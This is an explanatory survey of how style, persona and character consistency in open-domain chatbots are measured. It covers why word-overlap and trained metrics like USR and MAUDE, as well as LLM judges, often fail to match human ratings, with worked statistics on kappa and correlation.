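# Measuring style control and stable character in open-domain chatbots, and why automatic scores are hard to validate

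## What is being measured, and how an automatic score is checked against people

An open-domain chatbot converses on any subject and has no fixed task whose completion anyone could check. Its developers usually want it to speak in a particular style, which is the manner of a reply (sarcastic, formal, warm) as distinct from its content. A persona is the description of a speaker that developers give the chatbot to follow, while character is the pattern of style, traits and stated values that the chatbot actually shows across many replies. Style control means making a chatbot reply in a requested style. On chatbot leaderboards, however, it means adjusting a ranking of chatbots for the length and formatting of their answers, as in Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang's *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*.

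A developer who rewrites a persona or retrains a model needs to know how the change affected the character. Asking people is slow, and *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes further problems. Ratings of the same utterance differ widely, raters' scores shift with their mood, and human evaluation is too expensive to use during training. Researchers therefore use an automatic score as a proxy for human judgement, which then has to be checked against people's ratings.

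### Many good replies, and four questions about them

An engineer can score a restaurant-booking system by checking whether it booked the table, but chat has no such outcome. Suppose a user writes, "I burned dinner again." A warm chatbot might answer, "Oh no, how frustrating. Is any of it still edible?" A sarcastic one might answer, "The smoke alarm must feel so appreciated." A formal one might answer, "I am sorry to hear that. A lower heat and a timer would prevent most such accidents." All three replies are acceptable, though they share almost no words. Mehri and colleagues point out that nobody can collect enough reference answers to cover all the good replies to a message. Requesting one of these styles complicates scoring further, because the other two replies are then wrong even though they are acceptable responses to the message.

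Researchers can put at least four different questions to such a chatbot:

- Does the reply show the requested style?
- Is it a good reply?
- Do the chatbot's replies agree with one another in style, traits or stated facts?
- Does the character last when the conversation runs long or the user turns hostile?

A chatbot can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. The reply "Oh great, another message" is clearly sarcastic but doesn't help a user who has burnt their dinner. A chatbot can be warm in every reply yet say it lives in Lisbon at the start of a conversation and in Oslo at the end. Twenty friendly test messages, each in a new conversation, don't show how a chatbot would behave by the two-hundredth message of a quarrel.

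A single rating of overall quality blends these things together. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) tries to separate some of them. The study collected 400 conversations between people and four chatbots, averaging about 30 turns. Trained raters marked whether each chatbot turn showed each of 16 behaviours, including self-contradiction, empathy, ignoring the user and needless repetition. To compare the two methods, the study also had raters score whole conversations from 1 to 5 for quality and for consistency. Raters mostly agreed with each other more on the yes-or-no labels than on the 1-to-5 ratings.

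### What kinds of score there are

*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) represents an automatic score as a function $f(c, r, g)$, where $c$ is the conversation so far, $r$ is the chatbot's reply and $g$ is a model answer written by a person. Reference-based scores use $g$. The older ones count the words that $r$ and $g$ share, and they fail in chat because of replies like the three above. Reference-free scores use only $c$ and $r$.

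Two sorts of reference-free score matter most for style. A style classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to assign a style or persona label to text. It may use only the reply and not the conversation, which is enough to assess style but not quality. A judge is a general language model prompted to rate or label another model's output. Researchers can easily change what a judge measures by changing the prompt, but two teams with slightly different prompts may be measuring different things under the same name.

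### Correlation, agreement and kappa

To check an automatic score, researchers have people rate a set of replies, run the score on the same replies and compare the results. They can make this comparison in several ways, which do not all measure the same thing.

Pearson's correlation, $r$, is 1 when the automatic score rises in a straight line with the human one and 0 when there is no linear relation. It ignores a constant offset. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that always scores 0.3 points below people, whose correlation with them could be 0.95 even though its actual agreement is only moderate. Such an offset doesn't change the order of replies from less to more sarcastic, but it can badly distort a count of how many replies pass a fixed cut-off. In the paper's test of 54 judges, which marked answers right or wrong against a reference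 answer, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80, but nine of those 36 still agreed with the human raters clearly less than the raters agreed with one another.

Percentage agreement is the share of items that get the same label from both sides. It is easy to read, and it flatters any judge when one label is very common. Take 100 invented replies from a chatbot with instructions to be formal:

| | Judge: formal | Judge: not formal | Total |
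|---|---|---|---|
| Person: formal | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| Person: not formal | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The judge and the person agree on 90 replies out of 100, but a judge that answered "formal" every time would agree with the person on 93.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall proportions of labels:

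$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the table, both sides would choose "formal" by chance with probability 0.93 × 0.93 and "not formal" with probability 0.07 × 0.07, which add up to about 0.87. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the judge that always answers "formal" gets. A kappa of 0.23 is therefore poor, even though the judge is 90% accurate.

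Now suppose the 100 replies had been half formal and half not, with the same ten disagreements split evenly. Agreement is still 90%, but chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa is 0.80. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of replies as well as on the judge, and researchers differ over how to handle this. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, citing the "high agreement but low kappa" paradox that Cicchetti and Feinstein described in 1990. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) goes further, arguing that if the reference labels are known to be correct, the aim is accuracy on each class and a correction for chance is inappropriate. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the chance-corrected figures so that readers can tell real disagreement from an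 effect of skewed labels.

For style, the low kappa seems the more useful warning. A well-tuned chatbot is in style most of the time, so the developer is looking for the exceptions, and the judge in the table caught two out of seven. Printing the four counts would resolve most of the disagreement over which statistic to use, since readers can compute the others from them. High agreement with a low kappa is common enough in real data. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), two classifiers gave the same label to 82.3% of 3,232 items, with a kappa of 0.35.

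A gap between agreement and kappa can also have causes other than chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, and found agreement of 79% to 85% but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the difference to chance agreement, which they put at about one third, but at that level 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the remaining gap is probably because their agreement figures leave out pairs that people called a tie, while their kappas apparently include them.

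### Single replies and whole systems

A judge can be bad at scoring single replies and still be good at comparing chatbots. Item-level agreement is whether the judge and people agree about individual replies or pairs of replies. System-level agreement is whether they agree on the ranking of chatbots when researchers average over many replies or pairs.

An automatic judge can often disagree with people on individual comparisons and still rank two chatbots correctly. Suppose people prefer chatbot X to chatbot Y in 60% of comparisons, and the judge matches the human choice 65% of the time, with its errors falling at random. The judge then picks X in 0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 53% of comparisons. X's lead is smaller, but enough comparisons will still reveal it. If the errors are not random, for instance because the judge favours Y's longer replies, the judge can rank Y first, and more comparisons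 will only make that wrong result look more certain.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured both levels on the same 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users see two anonymous replies and vote for one. They had five judges decide each comparison again. For the rankings they used Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of 0.27 with the human votes but a tau of 0.89, meaning it reversed two of the 36 pairs among nine systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17, with 15 pairs reversed. Before running the judges, Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8, but the median was 0.67.

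Item-level errors averaged out for some judges but not for others, and nobody could have told which from the judges' verdicts alone. Part of the disagreement behind the low kappas must be noise in the human votes, since each comparison had a single vote from a single user. Where a judge did lean the same way as people, its verdicts were steadier than the human votes. Haiku reproduced the human preference from 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs with a clear gap, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight of them. Luna failed to reproduce the preference on 16 of the 23 at every sample size tested.

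The measured agreement between an automatic judge and people also depends on which systems are compared. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which is about evaluating search engines, warns that adding systems of very different quality raises the ranking correlation even if the judge cannot separate the best ones. Someone tuning a persona is usually comparing two versions of one chatbot, which is the hard case. How accurate the judge must be on each reply depends on how its scores are used. The in-character rate, the share of replies that show the intended style or persona, describes a whole system and can tolerate a good deal of random error, although the rate itself is correct only if the errors cancel out. A filter that blocks out-of-character replies before the user sees them works on one reply at a time, so averaging cannot reduce its errors.

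### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) attributes unreliability to random error and invalidity to systematic error. Both reliability and validity are properties of the score, not the chatbot, so a perfectly reliable judge may correctly rate a chatbot as inconsistent.

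Repeating a measurement does not remove a systematic error. A judge that labels a reply sarcastic whenever it contains the word "great" will give the same verdict every time, but it will be wrong about many friendly replies. Real judges show milder versions of this problem. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, near the maximum of 1. Yet when they showed it each pair of answers in both orders, the answer in one of the two positions won about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased judge.

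A reliability figure can depend on the answers being marked as well as on the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) computed a standard coefficient of internal consistency, which reflects how strongly scores on a checklist's items correlate, for a judge that was wrong on 4.7% of items. The coefficient was 0.52, the same as for error-free marks on the same answers. In simulations at the same error rate, changing how much the answers differed from one another could move the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. To assess the judge itself, a developer needs correct labels to compare it with, or at least several wordings of its prompt.

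*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct test of validity. The test is to edit a text in some ways that should leave the verdict alone and in others that should change it, with human annotators deciding which edits are which. Seven judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. They kept their verdict on 94.5% of the irrelevant edits and changed it on 31.9% of the relevant ones. A judge that always gives the same answer would score 100% and 0%, so a high score on irrelevant edits does not establish validity by itself. Each criterion needs its own lists of edits, because making a sentence more formal is irrelevant to whether a claim is justified but relevant to a judgment of tone.

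Agreement with people is only indirect evidence that an automatic score is valid, because it assumes that the human labels are valid. Raters often disagree, and even when they agree, they may have answered a different question from the one given to the judge. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that validated judges against the same human ratings of fluency in summaries. One gave the judge the raters' definition with a confusing addition, another wrote its own definition, and the third gave none. The rating scales also differed. "Warm" and "in character" are at least as open to interpretation as "fluent", so a correlation with human ratings of warmth means little unless we know how warmth was defined for the raters.

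## Scoring replies with and without a model answer: dialogue metrics from 2016 to 2022

When researchers began training neural networks to chat, many of them scored the results with tools borrowed from machine translation. These tools count the words that a machine's version shares with a human one, which suits translation because a sentence has only so many good translations. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) found that this barely works for conversation. Over the next six years, other groups first collected more model answers, then dropped them and trained networks to score replies directly. Prompted language models have since taken over most of this work. None of the earlier scores was designed to measure style, though some of the studies that tested them also asked people about consistency.

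### One model answer

BLEU, the best known of the translation scores, checks how many of a reply's words, and of its runs of two, three or four words, also occur in the model answer (the reference). If $P_n$ is the share of the reply's $n$-word runs that occur in the reference, then

$$\text{BLEU-}N = b \cdot (P_1 P_2 \cdots P_N)^{1/N}$$

where $b$ is a penalty for replies shorter than the reference. Because the shares multiply, a single zero makes the whole score zero, and many programs put a small number in its place. METEOR, a later variant, also accepts synonyms and words with the same stem. ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

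Liu and colleagues give an example of this failure. One speaker asks what to do tonight and the other suggests a film. The reference reply is a refusal, "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot replies, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" None of the chatbot's nine words is in the reference, so $P_1$ is zero and so is BLEU. Accepting synonyms would not help, because the two replies have opposite meanings, though both are acceptable.

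Embedding scores can match texts that use different words. They represent each word as a vector, and words that appear in similar surroundings get similar vectors. The simplest score averages the vectors in each text and measures the angle between the two averages. Another pairs each word with its nearest match in the other text, and a third keeps only the most extreme value in each dimension, which gives rarer words more weight. These scores capture the topic of a reply much better than its attitude, which is a serious fault when measuring warmth. In one Twitter exchange, a user wrote of never having felt sadder, and the proposed reply was "i'm just so happy for you". People rated the reply badly, but its embedding scores were high. Liu and colleagues suspect that the vector for "happy" is close to the one for "welcome", which was in the reference.

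For the human side of the comparison, 25 volunteers from a computer science department rated replies from 1 to 5 for how appropriate they were. They rated 100 replies to Twitter conversations and 100 to technical-support chats about Ubuntu, a computer operating system. Each conversation came with five replies: a random line, the output of three chatbot models, and a reply written by a person. Liu and colleagues then computed Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the items instead of their raw values. (Correlations in the rest of this history are Spearman's unless marked otherwise.)

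On Twitter, BLEU-2 correlated best with human ratings, at 0.36, and the other scores had correlations between 0.12 and 0.34. On Ubuntu, the highest correlation was 0.12, and none differed reliably from zero. These numbers are rough because they come from only 100 replies, and the 95% interval around 0.36 runs from about 0.17 to 0.52. Even the top of that range is far below the 0.95 correlation between two random halves of the raters, so noise in the human ratings cannot be the main problem.

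BLEU-2's modest correlation with human ratings also depended partly on punctuation and very common words. When Liu and colleagues removed them, the correlation on Twitter fell from 0.36 to 0.20. Replies within about six words of the reference's length had an average BLEU-1 of 0.17, against 0.10 for the rest, although people rated the two groups almost the same (2.66 and 2.57). A persona that makes a chatbot terse or talkative would therefore change its BLEU score even if users liked the replies just as much.

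A score can also differ greatly between two chatbots without reflecting human judgments. On the Ubuntu data, the score based on averaged word vectors was 0.58 for one model and 0.13 for another, each with a margin of error of 0.003. Yet this score had no detectable relation to human ratings of single Ubuntu replies. It might still have ranked whole systems correctly, but Liu and colleagues did not test this, and the size of the gap is not evidence for it.

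### Several model answers

If the problem is that one reference cannot cover all the good replies, an obvious fix is to collect more references. In *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to write four extra replies at each of 6,740 points in DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations, then compared a chatbot's reply with every reference and kept the highest score.

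One of their examples is small enough to work through. A customer says "check please", and a chatbot answers "sure, i'll grab it and be right with you." Raters gave this 5 out of 5. The original reference was "ok, how was everything?" Counting punctuation marks and the "'ll" as separate items, the reply has 12 items and 11 neighbouring pairs. The only thing it shares with the reference is a comma. If the program counts the missing pairs as a tenth of a pair, BLEU-2 is

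$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12} \times \tfrac{0.1}{11}} \approx 0.0275$$

which is the figure that Gupta and colleagues report. The whole score comes from a comma and a constant in the software. One of the extra references was "i'll be right back with it." It shares seven items and two pairs with the reply, so the score rises to $\sqrt{7/12 \times 2/11}$, or about 0.33.

Gupta and colleagues tested 11 scores on 500 replies to 100 conversations, and the extra references improved every score's correlation with human ratings. The correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.21 for BLEU-2 and from 0.11 to 0.22 for METEOR. The highest was 0.28, for one of the embedding scores. With a single reference, replies written by people had lower BLEU-2 scores than those of three of the four chatbot models. With several references, the human replies scored highest by a wide margin. Some of their gain may be artificial, because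 the human reply being scored came from the same set as the extra references, and one worker wrote all four for a given conversation.

The gain levelled off between four and eight references, so adding more would not have closed the remaining gap. Dull replies also score higher when there are more references to match. The approach is almost unworkable for style control, because each new style would need its own set of references. The extra references for DailyDialog came to nearly 27,000 replies, and none would help to score a sarcastic chatbot unless the workers had happened to write sarcastic ones.

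### Training a network to recognise the real reply

Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, went further and dropped the reference answer. Their argument came from Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations about supplied facts, where researchers had been using a word-overlap score called F-1. A string of the ten most common words and punctuation marks, given as the answer to every message, beat a trained chatbot by 3.6 points on F-1.

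Their replacement exploits something that every collection of human conversations contains. At each point there is one reply that a person really gave, and every other line in the collection can serve as a wrong one. A network can learn to tell them apart without anybody rating anything. Mehri and Eskenazi built the USR score in three steps:

1. They took RoBERTa, a language model that guesses hidden words from the words on both sides, and trained it further on the conversations. To score a reply, they hide its words one at a time and add up the log-probabilities that RoBERTa gives to the true words. This part is meant to capture whether the reply is understandable and natural.
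2. They trained the same network on pairs of a context and a reply, where the reply was either the real one or a random one. The score is the network's probability that the reply is real. One version sees the conversation and the fact that the speaker is supposed to use, and the other sees only the fact.
3. They combined the parts into one number with a regression, whose weights came from human ratings of how five separate qualities add up to overall quality.

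They tested USR on Topical-Chat and on PersonaChat, where crowdworkers play characters described in a few sentences. For PersonaChat, these descriptions replace the fact. Three annotators, all dialogue researchers, rated each reply. The table shows USR's correlation with their ratings next to the average correlation between pairs of annotators.

| Quality | Topical-Chat: USR | Topical-Chat: annotators | PersonaChat: USR | PersonaChat: annotators |
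|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Natural | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Fits the conversation | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Interesting | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Uses the fact or persona | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Overall quality | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

USR was a real advance over reference-based metrics, the best of which reached 0.34 for overall quality on Topical-Chat and 0.25 on PersonaChat. USR's figures are probably a little high, because Mehri and Eskenazi chose which part of USR to use for each quality by looking at the same ratings. They also report that USR ranked whole systems perfectly on both collections, but there were only five systems in one and four in the other, counting human writers as a system, and a random ordering of four systems is right one time in 24. Mehri and Eskenazi recommend using USR alongside human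 evaluation to tune a model during development, and advise against using it to claim that one method beats another.

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation*, built a similar score called MAUDE, trained with a wider range of wrong replies. A small language model converts each turn of the conversation into a vector, and a second network processes those vectors in order. A classifier then compares the result with the reply's vector and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Training on PersonaChat pushes the score towards 1 for the real reply and towards 0 for a false one. Some false replies are the real reply with its words shuffled, dropped or repeated. Others are well-formed sentences that belong elsewhere, such as a line from another conversation. Sinha and colleagues also paraphrased the real reply by translating it into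 another language and back, and treated the paraphrases as correct.

MAUDE was much better at detecting broken sentences than replies taken from a different conversation. On average, its score fell by 0.87 when words were repeated and by 0.73 when they were out of order, but by only 0.29 when the reply came from another conversation. Sinha and colleagues also averaged MAUDE's scores over each conversation and compared them with human ratings that another team had collected for 28 versions of a chatbot. The correlation was 0.73 for inquisitiveness and 0.37 for fluency. It was between 0.20 and 0.25 for being interesting, engaging and making sense, about 0.1 for listening and for seeming human, and roughly zero for avoiding repetition. The mean correlation was 0.24 across all eight qualities and 0.17 without inquisitiveness.

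### Why the training signal misses style and consistency

USR's retrieval part and MAUDE are both trained to distinguish a reply that a person actually gave from one that doesn't belong. In the burned-dinner example, a random line about football is easy to reject, but the warm and sarcastic replies both fit, and the training data doesn't indicate which one the developer wanted. If most of the training conversations are friendly, as small talk between strangers tends to be, the sarcastic reply may even score lower for being unusual. MAUDE's paraphrases also tend to make it less sensitive to style, because they train the network to give the same score when the wording changes, and style is largely a matter of wording.

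A network trained with randomly chosen replies as its wrong answers also gets few examples of inconsistency, because random replies seldom directly contradict an earlier statement. If a chatbot has said that it lives in Lisbon and then writes, "I love living in Oslo," the new reply is still fluent and on topic. Training the network to catch such contradictions would require including them among the wrong answers. Repetition may be even harder to catch, because a reply that repeats an earlier line closely resembles the rest of the conversation.

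One part of USR, the retrieval network that sees both the conversation and the persona, comes closest to measuring a persona. On its own, it had a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings of whether a PersonaChat reply used the persona. Its training signal happens to match this target, since real speakers often drew on their own persona and random lines drew on someone else's. But the score rewards mentioning the persona's facts, so a chatbot could do well by bringing up its job as a beekeeper in every reply, regardless of tone.

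Mehri and Eskenazi's FED, also from 2020, needs neither references nor wrong replies. It uses DialoGPT, a language model trained on Reddit conversations, to estimate how likely a user would be to respond with various follow-ups written in advance. The score is higher when positive follow-ups are more likely than negative ones. In principle a developer could write follow-ups about style ("Why are you being so formal?"), although real users rarely comment on a chatbot's tone.

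### How the scores did on other people's data

Developers had tested most of these scores on data they had collected themselves. Yeh and colleagues tested 23 of them against ten sets of human ratings, and most did best on the data their developers had used. The table shows correlations for single replies. It includes DEB, a network trained on relevant replies and misleading irrelevant ones, all written by people for the purpose.

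| Source of the conversations | METEOR | USR | MAUDE | FED | DEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.08 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| PersonaChat | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| ConvAI2, an extension of PersonaChat | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.07 | 0.50 |
| DailyDialog | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 0.06 | 0.26 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 0.40 |
| Twitter | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
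| Chats with the chatbots Meena and Mitsuku | n/a | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

MAUDE worked on PersonaChat and a closely related dataset, but almost nowhere else. USR worked on more datasets, and Yeh and colleagues count it among the four best scores for single replies, along with DEB, GRADE and USL-H. DEB is the only score in the table with a reliably positive correlation in every row. It was weakest on Topical-Chat, but it did better than every other score in the comparison on DailyDialog and EmpatheticDialogues. This suggests that the choice of wrong replies used in training matters a great deal, and that a network learns more from plausible wrong replies than from random ones.

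The chatbots under test mattered as much as the conversations. USR's correlation of 0.06 on DailyDialog was measured on replies from fairly capable models. On two other sets built from the same source, where the replies came mostly from older, simpler networks, USR reached about 0.64. METEOR's good results on Topical-Chat and Twitter also came from weak chatbots, whose worst replies are easy to spot. As chatbots improved, their replies became harder to score accurately, and a metric's correlation on older models was a poor guide to its performance on newer ones.

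Scores for whole conversations were no more stable. On the Meena and Mitsuku chats, the correlation with ratings was 0.55 for a network named DynaEval and 0.32 for FED. On 2,200 conversations from a 2020 competition, the correlations were only 0.10 and 0.12. The best score on that set, FlowScore, had a correlation of only 0.14 with ratings of individual conversations but 0.90 with the ranking of the 20 systems, so it worked well there only when averaged. On the Meena and Mitsuku chats, its correlation was zero. Yeh and colleagues also found that many of the scores became less accurate as the conversation grew longer, particularly those built on BERT, a language model that reads only a limited stretch of text. This makes them less useful for measuring stable character, because a chatbot may take many turns to slip out of character.

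### Ratings from live conversations

Weak correlations could also come from unreliable human ratings. To collect better ones, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, had crowdworkers chat with six chatbots each, sending at least ten messages, and then rate every conversation from 0 to 100 on seven statements, one of which was that the chatbot was consistent throughout. One chatbot was deliberately bad and answered with random, scrambled lines. Ji and colleagues discarded any worker whose ratings did not clearly separate it from the rest, which removed 31% of workers in the first collection and 44% in the second. They also adjusted for how harsh each remaining worker was.

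The two collections gave nearly the same overall scores for the ten systems, with a Pearson correlation of 0.969. The correlation was 0.90 for consistency and 0.65 for how robotic the chatbot seemed. The scores are averages over about 100 conversations per system in the first collection, and the systems ranged from decent to very poor. For single conversations, the correlation between two workers' ratings was most often between 0.6 and 0.7. Ji and colleagues also tested every pair of systems for a significant difference, and the results from the two collections matched for 84% of the pairs. This agreement is high enough for the ratings to serve as a standard for ranking systems.

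Five of the ten systems had a persona, and the other five were the same models without one. In the first collection, workers rated four of the five models higher overall without the persona, and they also rated four of the five as more consistent without it. The workers had chosen their own topics, which may have put a chatbot with a fixed persona at a disadvantage. But when Ji and colleagues told workers to talk about something from the persona, four of the five models still got higher overall ratings without it.

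The word-overlap scores correlated negatively with the overall human ratings, with Pearson coefficients of −0.88 for BLEU-4, −0.80 for ROUGE-L and −0.32 for METEOR. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Ji and colleagues computed these scores on a fixed test set and not on the live chats, where no reference exists. Still, a developer who chose among the ten systems by BLEU would have picked one that users disliked.

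Ji and colleagues ran FED and USR on the live conversations. The table gives Pearson correlations. Ratings for repetition are reversed so that a higher rating always means a better chatbot. The last column covers the part of USR that checks a reply only against the supplied facts.

| Human rating | FED | USR | USR, facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.59 | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| Consistent | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
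| Stays on topic | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Interesting | 0.03 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| Avoids repetition | 0.84 | −0.71 | −0.57 |

With ten systems, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to differ reliably from zero. Ji and colleagues computed 48 correlations, so two or three would pass by chance, and the 0.65 for consistency is weak evidence at best. The correlations for repetition are larger. Chatbots that repeated themselves more got higher USR scores, which fits the way the training works. A developer who used the facts-only part to improve consistency might well produce a chatbot that keeps reciting its persona.

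USR's −0.23 is also a sharp drop from its perfect ranking in 2020. The PersonaChat systems in the 2020 test were similar in kind to some that Ji and colleagues used, but there were only four, one of them a human writer, and the annotators rated single replies instead of conversations they had taken part in.

### What came after

Researchers now mostly ask a general language model to do the rating, but small models do not yet reliably match human ratings. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict how students had rated their conversations with six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on ten qualities. Entrants could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so the results are little evidence of how the largest models perform. The winner was the organisers' baseline, an 8-billion-parameter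 Llama model with a simple prompt. Its average correlation with the students' ratings was 0.17 on the 120 test conversations.

Even that number overstates the baseline's performance. The organisers averaged the absolute values, in case some teams had reversed the scale for a quality, so a correlation of −0.11 for trust raised the baseline's average. With the signs kept, the average is 0.12. The baseline did reasonably well on overall quality (0.38) and on avoiding repetition (0.39). Its correlation for empathy, the quality closest to style, was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few conversations. All the automatic scores also ranked Mistral's chatbot much higher than the students had.

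Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, tested both prompted models and networks trained on human ratings. On held-out conversations, their trained regression reached correlations of 0.79 for relevance and for proactivity, but on the test set these fell to −0.10 and 0.08. The prompted models averaged 0.22 on the held-out conversations and 0.15 on the test set. They suspect overfitting, but they also point to the labels, because each conversation had a single rater and the rating scales differed between the training and test data. On some qualities nominally scored from 0 to 100, most of the training scores lay between 6 and 10, perhaps because many raters thought the maximum was 10. A network could have achieved a high correlation on such data partly by recognising which batch a conversation came from.

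Human-likeness is closer to style than most of the qualities in these studies, and the evidence on whether automatic scores can measure it is mixed. The pilot study *Comparing Automatic Metrics with Human Perceptions* found that an automatic score for anthropomorphism (how human a text seems) did not agree well with users' impressions of three chatbots built on language models. *Multi-turn evaluation of anthropomorphic behaviours in large language models* (2025) reports that its automated ratings did match people's perceptions in an experiment where 1,101 participants interacted with a chatbot. The larger experiment deserves more weight because three chatbots are too few to establish much about a ranking, but it validated only its own scoring method.

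## Controlling 217 styles and scoring them with a classifier that is right 13% of the time

The scores in the last section don't take the requested style as an input, so they can't show whether a chatbot is sarcastic when its developer wants sarcasm. A style classifier can, because the developer can count how often its label for a reply matches the request. *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* (Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues, 2020) tried this with 217 styles. Its classifier picked the right label for only 13.0% of human-written replies. The same classifier labelled the conversations the chatbots learned from and then scored what they wrote.

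### Labels that record an instruction

The styles come from *Image-Chat* (Shuster, Humeau and colleagues, 2018), a collection of conversations about photographs. Crowdworkers wrote three-turn conversations between two speakers, each with a style drawn at random from a list of 215. A worker assigned the style "peaceful" wrote, "I'm so thankful for this delicious food." The label records the style the worker was asked to use, and a reader might describe the result differently. When other annotators checked part of the data, they judged that 83.1% of the utterances clearly fitted the assigned style.

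Writing a remark that fits a style is much easier than identifying the style from the remark. The remark about the food fits "peaceful", but it fits "appreciative", "happy" and "sweet" at least as well, which are also on the list. Some labels are almost impossible to tell apart. "Articulate" and "eloquent" have the same explanation in brackets ("well-spoken, expressive"). "Compassionate" is explained as "sympathetic, warm", but "sympathetic" and "warm" are also labels, as are "caring", "kind", "empathetic" and "considerate". A vain speaker could be labelled "arrogant", "conceited", "haughty", "pompous", "narcissistic" or "egocentric".

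To build the classifier, Smith and colleagues took a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on Reddit conversations, and gave it one output per style. They count 217 styles rather than 215 because two extra labels appear in a handful of examples. They trained it on the second and third turns of the Image-Chat conversations, since the first turn depends more on the photograph. The classifier takes the reply and the line before it as input, because a remark may be sarcastic only in context. Including the previous line barely helps, since accuracy is 12.6% without it.

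An accuracy of 13.0% is about 28 times the chance rate of 0.5%, but it is hard to interpret by itself. A classifier that always found the right family of eight near-synonyms and then guessed within it would be right 12.5% of the time, and it would measure a general trait such as warmth well. Another classifier might recognise a few unusual styles perfectly and guess at the rest, with about the same overall accuracy. To tell these cases apart, a developer would need to know which styles the classifier confuses with each other.

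### Three methods, and a second use for the classifier

Smith and colleagues adapted three existing methods of style control to the same underlying chatbot. Retrieve-and-style-transfer looks up a human reply that suits the conversation and has the chatbot rewrite it in the target style. Plug-and-play control leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged. Before each new word, it uses a small classifier of the chatbot's internal state to adjust that state several times towards the target style. Conditioned generation trains the chatbot on many examples labelled by style, then adds the name of the target style to the end of the conversation.

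On ordinary conversations, conditioned generation matched the target style 5.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% for retrieval. In a separate comparison, it matched the style 7.1% of the time and took 1.7 seconds per reply, while plug-and-play control matched it 1.7% of the time and took 46 seconds.

The chatbot trained directly on Image-Chat kept referring to photographs that the user could not see, so Smith and colleagues used Image-Chat only to train the classifier. They then used the classifier to assign a style label to each line in four collections of text-only conversation: ConvAI2 and EmpatheticDialogues, which appeared in the last section; Wizard of Wikipedia, in which speakers draw on encyclopedia articles; and BlendedSkillTalk, which mixes the skills of the other three. No person chose or checked these labels. Smith and colleagues trained three chatbots on the labeled conversations.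 The training data for C100 included the label with every example, for C75 with three quarters of them, and for C0 with none.

The labels look sensible overall. The classifier's most common label was "knowledgeable" in Wizard of Wikipedia (17.5% of lines) and "sympathetic" for the listeners in EmpatheticDialogues (6.9%). Some rankings are odd, though: "rustic" was the second most common label in BlendedSkillTalk, and "absentminded" was fifth among the EmpatheticDialogues listeners. The chatbots also learned from individual lines, whose labels may be much noisier than the totals.

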